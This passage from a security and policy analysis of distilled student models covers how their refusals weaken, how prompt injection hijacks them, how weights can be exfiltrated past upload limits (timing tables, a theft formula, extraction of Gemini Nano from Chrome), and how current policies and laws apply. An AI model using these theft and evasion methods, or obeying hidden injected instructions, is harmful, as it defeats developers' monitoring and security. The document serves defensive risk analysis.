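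Scaling up could change the result. Korean and multiplication are easy to separate from what the researchers wanted to keep, but skill at attacking software is hard to separate from skill at writing and repairing it. A strong student might also work out some of the missing material from its remaining abilities. Someone who steals a much larger student may have far more computing power for restoring the ability than the researchers used in their tests.

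The method should also work less well with some kinds of distillation. Students pruned from a teacher keep many of its weights, which is similar to using a low α, so the ability may remain in them. Training on the hidden states of earlier layers is also risky, because an unlearned teacher may still compute the unwanted knowledge there and suppress it only in its last layers. These are inferences from Lee and colleagues' experiments, which used the model's outputs. Like the security argument, they favour a student with new weights that learns from text or probabilities.

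### Why safety behaviour transfers less well

The students that DeepSeek trained on R1's written answers learned a great deal of mathematics but became worse at refusing harmful requests. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* that a distilled R1 model performed worse on safety tests than the Llama model it started from, which Meta had trained to refuse such requests. R1 itself was also clearly less safe than OpenAI's o3-mini, so the student lost some of its safety behavior while learning from a model with weak safety behavior of its own.

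A large part of this loss may come from further training of any kind. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that training a model on harmless instruction data could also weaken its refusals. Distillation involves a lot of such training, usually on mathematics, code and general questions that never call for a refusal.

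Imitating a teacher on everyday prompts teaches the student little about what the teacher would refuse. Filtering out every prompt about weapons, to keep the student from learning weapons skills, makes this worse because it also removes the teacher's refusals on that subject. The company therefore has to add safety training after distillation, using harmful requests paired with refusals.

Small models can be as good as large ones at refusing if the developer does this work. Anthropic tested the last two Haiku models and Opus 5.5 without the extra safeguards in its products:

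| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful coding requests refused | 66.6% | 84.3% | 81.0% |
| Harmful computer-use tasks refused | 58.9% | 82.6% | 79.5% |
| Attackers who succeeded within 15 attempts using hidden instructions | 83.2% | 7.1% | 1.0% |

Haiku 5.5 refuses harmful requests slightly more often than Opus 5.5, but attackers can hijack it more easily by hiding instructions in an email or web page. It is weakest when operating a computer through the screen, where 24.4% of attackers succeeded. Resisting these attacks may depend more on general ability than refusing openly harmful requests does.

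In tests with instructions hidden in search results and software tools, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra resisted 94.6% of attacks, Sol 91.0% and Luna 89.7%, so resistance did not decline steadily with size across the three models. None of these companies has published the same safety scores for a known student before distillation, after distillation and after its final safety training, which would show how much that training repairs.

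Safeguards outside the model can also make up for weaker refusals. GPT-5.5 Instant did worse than earlier models on some of OpenAI's biological safety tests when it relied on its own refusals, but it did much better once OpenAI added its automated monitors. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that watch a model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer. It lists them for Sol and Terra but not for Luna. These monitors run on the company's servers, separately from the student's weights.

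## Is a student model easier to steal and to use than its teacher?

A student is much easier to steal than its teacher and much cheaper to run. A model with 30 billion one-byte weights takes up 30 GB, so it copies about 33 times as fast as the 1 TB example teacher, and it runs on one GPU, while the teacher needs a server with eight. There are usually more copies of the student, too. A thief gains less from a weaker model, but sometimes still enough that the company needs to guard it closely.

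### Time to copy

The table shows how long a thief would need to copy each model out of a data centre using the whole connection or the whole allowance. The 4 GB model is about the size of Gemini Nano, Google's small model that runs in Chrome.

| Outgoing data | Teacher, 1 TB | Student, 30 GB | Phone or laptop model, 4 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 4 minutes | 32 seconds |
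| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 40 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 6.7 hours | 53 minutes |
| 30 GB per day | 33 days | 1 day | 3.2 hours |
| 10 GB per day | 100 days | 3 days | 9.6 hours |
| 4 GB per day | 250 days | 7.5 days | 1 day |
| 50 GB per year | 20 years | 7 months | 29 days |

Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing data alongside Claude Opus 4, explaining that they turn the large size of the weights into an advantage for the defender. The defender loses most of that advantage with a student. At a limit of 4 GB a day, copying out the teacher would take eight months, while copying out the smallest model would take a day.

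Students also send out more legitimate data. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that a company's best model may generate about as many tokens in its lifetime as it has weights. Weaker models often generate many times more, so upload limits protect them less well or are harder to apply. RAND's suggested SL4 limit of 5% of a model's size per year would allow the 30 GB student only 1.5 GB a year. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* puts OpenAI's total text output at roughly 1 TB a day, a rate at which 1.5 GB would last about two minutes.

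Even if a second server checks the answers, an attacker could hide up to 5 GB a day in the traffic, enough to steal the teacher in 200 days and the student in six. A real company spreads its traffic over many models and data centres, so it could set a lower limit at each site.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, give a formula for an attacker who controls the server and hides the weights in answers to his own accounts:

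T = M × c / (E × N × s)

T is the number of days the theft takes, M is the size of the model and c is the fraction of that size left after compression. Each of the thief's N accounts receives an amount E of output per day, and he can use a share s of it to carry stolen data. If the company has a probability p of noticing him each day, he succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T.

For example, suppose his accounts receive 3 GB a day in total, he can use 10% of it, and he compresses either model to an eighth of its size. Stealing the teacher would take 417 days, and stealing the student would take 12.5. With a 1% chance of detection per day, he would have a 1.5% chance of getting the teacher and an 88% chance of getting the student.

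Compression to an eighth means one bit per weight, which is close to what Brown and colleagues achieved. They compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight and repaired it with 1 billion tokens of further training, which left its MMLU accuracy 1.6% lower than the original's. They also found signs that larger models compress better, and suggest that one with 70 billion weights might shrink to 0.1 bits per weight. At that rate, a teacher with 1 trillion weights would fit in 12.5 GB, less than the uncompressed student. The 0.1-bit estimate is based on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, not on a test of the repaired model, and repairing a model of that size would take a large cluster.

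### Using a student to shield the teacher

Some proposals for protecting the teacher put a weaker model outside the protected zone. In Redwood Research's version, the same weak model runs both inside and outside the zone, and the teacher's servers use its probabilities to compress the answers they send. A token to which the weak model gives probability q takes log₂(1/q) bits, so predictable text takes almost none. The average number of bits per token is the cross-entropy between the two models, which is also the quantity that distillation minimises. In the tea example it is 1.28 bits, of which only 0.08 comes from the student's errors. Redwood Research considers a hundredfold reduction in traffic plausible, but is very unsure.

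*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to send even less data. A small model asks a large one ten yes-or-no questions about its own attempt at a problem, and only the ten answers are transmitted. This closed 23 to 72% of the gap between the models on easier tests and 7 to 38% on harder ones. On the easier tests, most of the gain came from the small model checking its own work.

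Both schemes assume that the company can tolerate losing the small model. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that the layers might add nothing if every model above a certain size is extremely dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI now give their smallest models some of the same risk ratings as much larger ones, which weakens this assumption.

### The machines a thief needs

Public models of similar size show what hardware the teacher and the student would each need. According to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, that model's 1.6 trillion weights take up about 865 GB when stored as a mix of four-bit and eight-bit numbers, and fit on one server with eight GPUs. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that the larger Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, barely fits on eight NVIDIA B300 GPUs and otherwise needs 16 B200s. vLLM's *Qwen3.5 27B* lists a single 40 GB GPU for that model, which is close in size to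 the example student.

The table multiplies these numbers by two sets of late-2026 prices: list prices from the cloud company Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* and market estimates from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

| Model | GPUs | Nebius, per hour | Market estimate, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 B200 | $136.00 | $152.32 |
| Kimi K3 | 8 B300 | $76.00 | $86.80 |
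| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8 H200 | $43.20 | $55.04 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion weights | 1 H100 | $4.50 | $2.95 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion weights | 1 L40S | from $1.55 | not given |

At list price, running the cheapest teacher-sized model for 30 days costs about $31,000, compared with about $1,100 for the student-sized one. These are the minimum costs of running each model at all. The gap per answer is smaller because a large server can handle many requests at once.

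Neither sum would stop a government or a well-funded criminal group. The difference matters more for poorer thieves and for what happens after the theft. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal tools such as takedown requests work. At four bits per weight, the student fits on one high-end gaming GPU with 24 GB of memory, so a thief can run it at home without a cloud company noticing.

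### Where the copies are

Suppose a company has 10,000 GPUs. It can run 1,250 copies of a teacher that fills eight GPUs, or 10,000 copies of a student that fills one. A thief who reads the memory of a single GPU gets the whole student but only about an eighth of the teacher.

Small models also tend to spread beyond the developer's own data centres. Companies sell them on speed and price, so they have good reason to run them in more regions, close to their users. When Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, customers could use it through Amazon's and Google's clouds as well as Anthropic's own service. These partners also host Anthropic's larger models, but the volume of cheap requests to small models gives each partner a reason to run more copies of them.

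Running a model on specialised chips can involve another company's hardware and staff. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller version of its coding model, on chips from Cerebras. Google offers Gemini models through Google Distributed Cloud on servers in customers' own buildings, where the customer controls physical access.

Weights that developers shared with outsiders have leaked before. RAND's two examples of leaked leading models are Meta's first Llama, which Meta had given to approved researchers, and a Mistral model, which Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked.

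### Models on phones and laptops

When a company ships a model to devices, extracting it can be as simple as copying a file. Google's 2023 report on the first Gemini models describes one such model, Gemini Nano, as distilled. On desktop computers, Chrome stores it in the user's folder as weights.bin. *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0*, a user's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists the folder and file format and explains how to run the model with MediaPipe, Google's public toolkit. Hugging Face also hosts a second copy, of 1.78 GB, which oongaboongahacker posted in *Gemini-Nano / weights.bin*.

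Google still distributes the model. It told Android Authority in 2026 that Nano powers scam detection and other features in Chrome without sending the user's data to the cloud. Every update downloads the complete model again, according to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome*. Google's *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM* describes its use on laptops and watches too. The files are now about 4 GB, and Microlink, a maker of developer tools, explains how to pack them and use them on other machines. Apple can likewise distil Gemini into models that run on its devices, according to MacRumors' *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini*.

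Phones protect files better than a browser folder does, and a manufacturer can encrypt the weights. But the device has to decrypt them to run the model, and if one owner among millions extracts them, everyone can get a copy. The developer can't take the weights back after that. Chrome deletes Nano from computers that run short of disk space, but this doesn't remove copies on other sites.

A company should therefore treat a model as public once it ships to devices, and test it before release as it would an open-weight model. Encryption may delay extraction, but the company should not rely on it to contain a dangerous ability.

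### How much a stolen student is worth

The extraction of Nano probably did Google little harm, because Google already gives away small Gemma models that run on the same kinds of device. NTIA recommends judging open models in the same way, counting only the risk that a model adds to what is already available. It also warns that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another.

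Whether a student that runs on servers is worth stealing depends on the thief's hardware. The August 2026 release of DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 62.7 on the programming test DeepSWE and 87.9 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to vLLM, up from 12.8 and 72.1 for the preview version. Anyone who can rent eight GPUs can download and run it, so they have little reason to steal a weaker 30 GB model. Someone with one GPU can run only the open models that fit on it, such as Qwen3.5 27B. For them, a closed student that matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a single GPU would still be worth stealing, even though an open model already has the same ability.

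Published results are not enough to tell how often closed students have such a lead. The safety reports for GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 mostly compare each model with its developer's other models. A developer can check whether its student has this lead by running the best open-weight models of the same size through its own dangerous-ability tests, with refusals removed from all the models.

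Small models also go out of date quickly. Google released four Flash models in 106 days, and OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant after about three months. Obsolescence protects a teacher better than a student. A teacher that takes 200 days to steal may be obsolete by the time the theft is complete, while a student stolen at the same rate in six days is still current, and the thief can then steal its successor. A stolen model also remains just as able to help with hacking after the developer replaces it.

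Open-weight models may also improve more slowly. EconoTimes reported in November 2026 that US limits on computing could delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5 into 2027 and lengthen the time between Moonshot AI's releases from six months to a year or more. A stolen student model would then stay ahead of open-weight models for longer.

A company's expected loss from theft can be larger for the student than for the teacher, even if the student is worth less, because the student is easier to steal. In the example with a 1% daily chance of detection, the attacker was 58 times as likely to get the student as the teacher. With equal numbers of attempts on each, the expected losses would be equal if the student were worth 1/58 as much as the teacher. A student that does most of a company's paid work is probably worth more than that.

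### What else the student gives away

A stolen student is also a good starting point for training. Brown and colleagues gave random weights the same 1 billion tokens of further training as their compressed model, and the result scored no better than chance on MMLU. Those tokens were only about 0.01% of what the original model had trained on, so nearly all of the compressed model's ability came from its weights, even at about one bit each. A thief could continue training the student with reinforcement learning or on answers collected from the teacher through ordinary accounts. The student may learn from those answers more easily than an open model would, since students learn better from teachers that reason as they do.

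The files can also reveal something about the teacher. A shared vocabulary, for example, linked Apple's on-device model to Google's Gemma 3. Draft models, which are small models that guess several tokens ahead for the large model to check in one pass, could reveal more. The company Inferact trained one for Kimi K3 that raised the speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens per second. It works from K3's intermediate states and has the same type of attention, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another. vLLM describes this openly because K3 is public, but a thief who took a closed model's draft model could learn the size of the teacher's intermediate states and something of its design. This would be a smaller loss than losing the weights, since many employees know the design anyway and RAND considers it harder to keep secret.

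A thief can also attack the stolen student as often as he likes without being monitored. Because the student imitates the teacher, some of the prompts that get past the student's refusals may work on the teacher too.

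## How much protection do company policies and laws require for students?

Company policies mostly base a model's protection on what it can do in tests, so a student is rated separately from its teacher. Laws mostly base it on the computing power used in training. California's law and New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, can therefore miss a student trained with little computing power, even if its teacher took a lot. The European Commission tries to close this gap by adding the computing power used to train the teacher to the student's total.

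### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect in July. The policy matches dangerous abilities with protections, and it separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

| What the AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Security it recommends for the industry |
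|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | At least ASL-3 protections, for more kinds of use | Roughly RAND's SL4 |
| Automate AI research, or help double the pace of AI progress | Research into much stronger security, and logs of all critical development work | Roughly SL4, plus controls on the most privileged employees |

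Anthropic does not commit to the last column. It argues that if one company paused to build stronger defences while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its own plan names the same standard for a student that reaches only the first row as for a teacher that reaches the second.

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) described ASL-3 as protecting weights against most attackers outside governments. The standard excludes state programmes that target the company, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and insiders with lasting access to systems that process weights. A researcher who runs a distillation job with the teacher's weights loaded may be one of these insiders. RAND's SL3 does cover insiders. In 2025, Anthropic explained excluding insiders from ASL-3 by saying that few employees could steal a model, and that mass misuse would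 more likely come from a universal jailbreak, a prompt that reliably gets past a model's safeguards.

The same report lists ten security controls. One is the limit on outgoing data, which does little to protect a 30 GB student. Others work equally well for models of any size, such as requiring a second employee to approve access to weights and blocking copies to storage outside the company's perimeter. Anthropic's non-binding plan from October 2024 also listed research tools that give staff no direct access to weights, an arrangement close to a teacher service (Anthropic, 2026).

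Anthropic's policy has no rule for students. It mentions distillation only in its change log, which explains why Anthropic stopped promising in 2024 to protect its less capable models against outsiders' distillation attacks. In its February report, Anthropic rated each commercial model on its own ability and found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 needed ASL-3, while Haiku 4.5 did not. It did not evaluate fine-tuned versions because it presumed they were about as capable as the models they came from. That is reasonable after light fine-tuning, but distillation can change a small model's ability far more.

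A product's name also doesn't always show which weights need protection. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), but Fable 5 has broader filters that block dangerous requests. The filters run outside the model, so someone who stole Fable 5's weights would have the same model as Mythos 5.

### Teachers that no customer uses

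Anthropic's risk reports cover every publicly deployed model. They must cover an internal model only if it poses risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those of models in earlier reports. An unreleased teacher whose only new danger was in biology would not have to be covered, although its students could carry some of its dangerous ability into products. Anthropic may include such a model voluntarily.

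The August report covered an unreleased model, Model 2. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic keeps it for internal use. It is unknown whether Anthropic uses it as a teacher for other models. The February report mentioned internal models that produce training data, but none was then more capable than Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research can apply to the whole company. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met this threshold. It based this on its overall progress and the models it expected to build. A day earlier, it had published its view that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

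Both statements can be true, but if the company has crossed the threshold and none of its current models has, the policy does not specify which models' weights should move towards SL4. The teachers are the obvious ones to protect first. A student needs the same protection only if it could do much of the research itself.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model rated High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical must also have safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, explains that a High rating brings security controls in all three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Safeguards against misuse apply only to models that OpenAI releases. A High-rated teacher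 that OpenAI never releases should therefore still have secure weights.

The examples of covered models in OpenAI's framework include distilled models whose ability has risen unexpectedly. OpenAI thus treats a student as a smaller version of a model it has already assessed, unless there is a sign that the student is more than that. OpenAI also took this approach with the GPT-5.6 family. It reduces testing but can miss a student's particular strengths.

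According to the same commentary, the 2025 text did not specify safeguards for models rated Critical. OpenAI has since rated two models Critical in cybersecurity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was preparing a new version of the text and had paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it strengthened safeguards. A separate May 2026 document explains how OpenAI applies its practices to California's law and the EU's code of practice.

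Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, is also based on what a model can do. It defines levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the addition of Tracked Capability Levels and a stronger security standard called Security Level 2+. It also criticises Google DeepMind for relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability. Under a scheme like this, a Gemini Flash model would need the stronger standard only if it reached one of these levels itself, however strong its teacher was.

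### New York's abandoned clause on distillation

New York came close to regulating students directly. Its RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the additions and multiplications a computer performs. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), a model trained from such a system by "knowledge distillation" also counted as a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of computing.

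The Act defined knowledge distillation as a supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model with similar or equivalent capabilities. That definition left several kinds of student in doubt:

- A student that closed only half of the gap to its teacher might not have "similar" capabilities, even if it were still dangerous.
- A merged model is the same size as its specialist teachers, so it is not the smaller model that the definition requires.
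- On-policy distillation could fall outside the definition, because some versions train the student by reinforcement learning.

An amendment signed in March 2026 removed the clause before it took effect and adopted California's definition of a frontier model, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* also reports that the final law follows California's scope. The amended Act's main duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

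### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model.

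A large developer must publish and follow a framework for its frontier models. The framework must cover how the company protects unreleased weights from theft by outsiders or staff, and how it manages catastrophic risk from using these models internally. These requirements therefore apply to an unreleased teacher model above the threshold.

A law that covers models based on their training compute may cover a teacher but not its student. A student that starts from random weights is a new model, so the natural reading counts only the compute used to train the student. A pruned student is arguably a modified version of its teacher, in which case the teacher's training compute would count too. Two students with the same abilities could then have different legal status because one began as a copy of its teacher. No court appears to have ruled on this.

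### Why counting compute can miss a student

Training a model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, two to make a prediction and four to calculate the update. A teacher that only processes text needs about two. Suppose a teacher with 1 trillion weights trained on 30 trillion tokens, and then processed 1 trillion tokens for a student with 30 billion weights:

- **Teacher's training:** 6 × 10¹² × 3×10¹³ = 1.8×10²⁶ operations
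- **Teacher's work for the student:** 2 × 10¹² × 10¹² = 2×10²⁴
- **Student's training:** 6 × 3×10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 1.8×10²³

Training the student takes a thousandth of the computation used to train its teacher. The student's legal status depends on whether a law counts the student's computation or the teacher's.

| What the law counts | Total operations | Above 10²³ (EU: general-purpose model) | Above 10²⁵ (EU: presumed systemic risk) | Above 10²⁶ (California, New York) |
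|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 1.8×10²³ | Yes | No | No |
| That and the teacher's work for the student | 2.2×10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
| Both of these and the teacher's training | 1.8×10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Trained on its own, the student would need about 550 trillion tokens to cross the American threshold, 18 times the number used to train its teacher. Compute is a useful early signal for models trained from scratch, because developers can estimate it before training and regulators can check it. Distillation weakens the connection between compute and ability, because the student benefits from compute that is counted toward its teacher's total.

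New York's $5 million test would have had a similar problem. If an H100 GPU sustains 400 trillion operations a second and costs $2.95 to $4.50 an hour, the student's own training costs about $370,000 to $560,000. Including the teacher's compute for the student raises the total to between $4.5 million and $6.8 million. The law would have covered the student only if the teacher's compute counted as a cost of the "technique" and GPU prices were high enough.

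These are rough estimates. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which would greatly reduce the teacher's share.

### How the EU counts a student

The EU's AI Act requires developers to provide adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. According to the European Commission, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video.

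Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a distilled model's total includes the compute that went into the original model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The total also includes compute used to generate synthetic training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, so the total for a student trained only on its teacher's text would include the compute the teacher used to generate that text. By this method, the 30-billion-weight student is well over the threshold for systemic risk.

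The method can also be too broad. A phone model with a few billion weights would inherit its teacher's entire total, although it might be no more dangerous than models that anyone can download. Developers can contest the presumption of systemic risk, but the burden is on them to show that the student is weak. The guidelines are not binding, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* states, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission will still base its enforcement on them, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers.

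Companies can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with EU law. Signatories must protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them, but a model is exempt from this requirement if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights are public. The code also allows a lighter assessment for a model that scores no higher on relevant benchmarks than a similar model the company has already assessed in full. Both provisions could help the developer of a weak student.

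It is less clear whether the EU AI Act covers teacher models used only inside a company. The Act mainly regulates models on the EU market, and its preamble excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service offered to others. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers its teacher, but the Commission could respond that the product would not exist without the teacher.

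### Should a student get its teacher's protection?

These rules contain the beginnings of three positions on how to protect a student.

**A student should be protected like its teacher until tests show otherwise.** The EU's presumption works roughly this way. The best argument for this rule is that guarding a harmless student too closely for a few weeks only loses the company some time, while guarding a dangerous one too loosely may let its weights leak, and nobody can recall them. The company knows least about a student just after training, when the student is also easiest to keep in the protected zone. The rule also gives the company a reason to test early.

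The burden grows if the tests take a long time or never settle the question. Students are meant to be cheap and widely available, and SL4 protection would defeat that purpose. A permanent SL4 requirement would also treat a small classifier trained on a frontier model's answers like a frontier model.

One option is to **base a student's protection on its own test results**, which is close to what the companies do. Supporters can point out that harm depends on what a model can do, regardless of which model taught it. A rule based on the teacher would overprotect weak students and miss a small model that became dangerous through its own reinforcement learning. Test results also let a company match protections to each capability, for example when a student is strong in hacking but weak in biology.

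This approach depends on the quality of the tests, and Haiku 4.5's uneven virology scores show how misleading a single test can be. Tests also measure the student as the developer left it, but a thief can remove its refusals and train it further. A company under pressure to release will be tempted to treat an unclear result as a pass.

**One view is that a student needs protection only where it exceeds what is openly available.** The code's exemption follows this view. If anyone can download an equally capable model, strict security for the student prevents little additional harm and occupies staff who could be guarding the teacher. The argument is strong when the student and the open model are equal in every dangerous ability and run on the same hardware.

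The comparison is easy to get wrong, however, because a student that is weaker than the best open model overall can still be better at finding software flaws, and it may run on much cheaper hardware. If every developer judges its models against what is already available, each leak or release also lowers the standard for the next model. Anthropic's policy guards against this to some extent. The company commits to acknowledging significant absolute risk even where its models add little to the risk others already pose. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the report must be approved by the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

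The main disagreement between these positions is over how far to trust tests of dangerous ability. Perfect tests would make it unnecessary to presume anything about a student from its teacher, but current tests are imperfect, so the teacher's ability is useful evidence until the student's results arrive. After that, the student's own ability should decide its protection. The comparison with open models is best kept for choosing between ordinary protection and public release, once a company has found that the student is below every threshold for dangerous ability.

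### A procedure for rating students

No company or regulator has published the following procedure. It combines the three positions with the controls described earlier.

1. **Hold.** Keep the finished student in the protected zone at the teacher's security level. Let only test results leave.
2. **Test.** Remove the student's refusals, give it tools and many attempts at each task, and include long tasks. Test it again after a period of further training on dangerous subjects, to imitate what a thief would do. Run the teacher, the company's older frontier models and the best open models through the same tests.
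3. **Rate.** Rate each dangerous ability separately and let the highest rating set the protection. Treat an unclear result as if the student had reached the threshold.
4. **Choose where it may run.** Use the rating to decide which machines can hold the weights.
5. **Retest.** Repeat the tests after further training, after adding powerful new tools and at regular intervals.

| Result | Protection | Where the weights may be |
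|---|---|---|
| Reaches a threshold that requires SL4 for the teacher | SL4 | The protected zone only |
| Reaches a lower dangerous threshold, such as OpenAI's High | SL3 | The company's servers, and partners with equal security |
| Below every threshold, but better than open models on the same hardware | SL2 | Ordinary cloud servers |
| Below every threshold and no better than those models | No special protection for safety reasons | Anywhere, including phones and public download |

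A company may want stronger security than the table requires for commercial reasons.

Anthropic's 2024 policy offers a starting point for deciding when to retest a model. It called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing, or after six months of improvements to a finished model. The current policy instead calls for risk reports every three to six months. A small model can change too quickly for either schedule, because a short reinforcement-learning run takes little compute. Any run meant to improve a model's skill at hacking, biology or autonomous work should therefore trigger a retest, whatever its size.

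### Rating the 30-billion-weight student

Suppose the 1 TB teacher needs SL4 and the student has just finished training inside the zone. The student also starts at SL4. The company's testers remove the refusals from a copy of the student and train it further. Their budget should match that of the thieves they have in mind. A crime group could easily afford a month on an eight-GPU server.

The comparison should include Qwen3.5 27B, an open model that a thief can already run on one GPU, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which a thief can run on eight GPUs.

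Coding skill passes to students better than factual knowledge does, so a student could plausibly reach a High level in hacking while staying below the biology thresholds and doing much worse than its teacher on long tasks. It would then need SL3 protection because of its hacking ability.

The company could then sell access to the student from its own data centres and from partners that meet the same standard, but it could not put the student on customers' own servers or on phones. The student's security would depend mainly on controls that work whatever the model's size, such as requiring a second person to approve access, keeping copies off the company's research clusters and limiting the number of sites that hold the weights.

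A compressed copy of the student needs the same rating as the original until the company tests the copy. At four bits per weight, the student takes up 15 GB and may lose very little ability, so its smaller size alone doesn't justify weaker protection. A separate 4 GB phone model distilled from the student would go through the whole procedure as a new model. It would need a clear margin below every threshold, because the company could not recall it if a later test changed its rating.

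If the student instead reached a threshold that requires SL4, the company could hardly sell it, because RAND's suggested output limit would allow only about 375 million tokens of text a year across all customers. The company could keep the student for internal work or train a new one from a teacher with the dangerous ability removed. The new student would start again at the first step.

Suppose the student rated SL3 gets a month of reinforcement learning on security tasks, and a retest finds that it can now complete long attacks unaided. If the improved version is already on partners' servers, the company would have to withdraw it and confirm that the partners had deleted their copies. The company can avoid this by testing and rating the improved version before its weights leave the protected zone.
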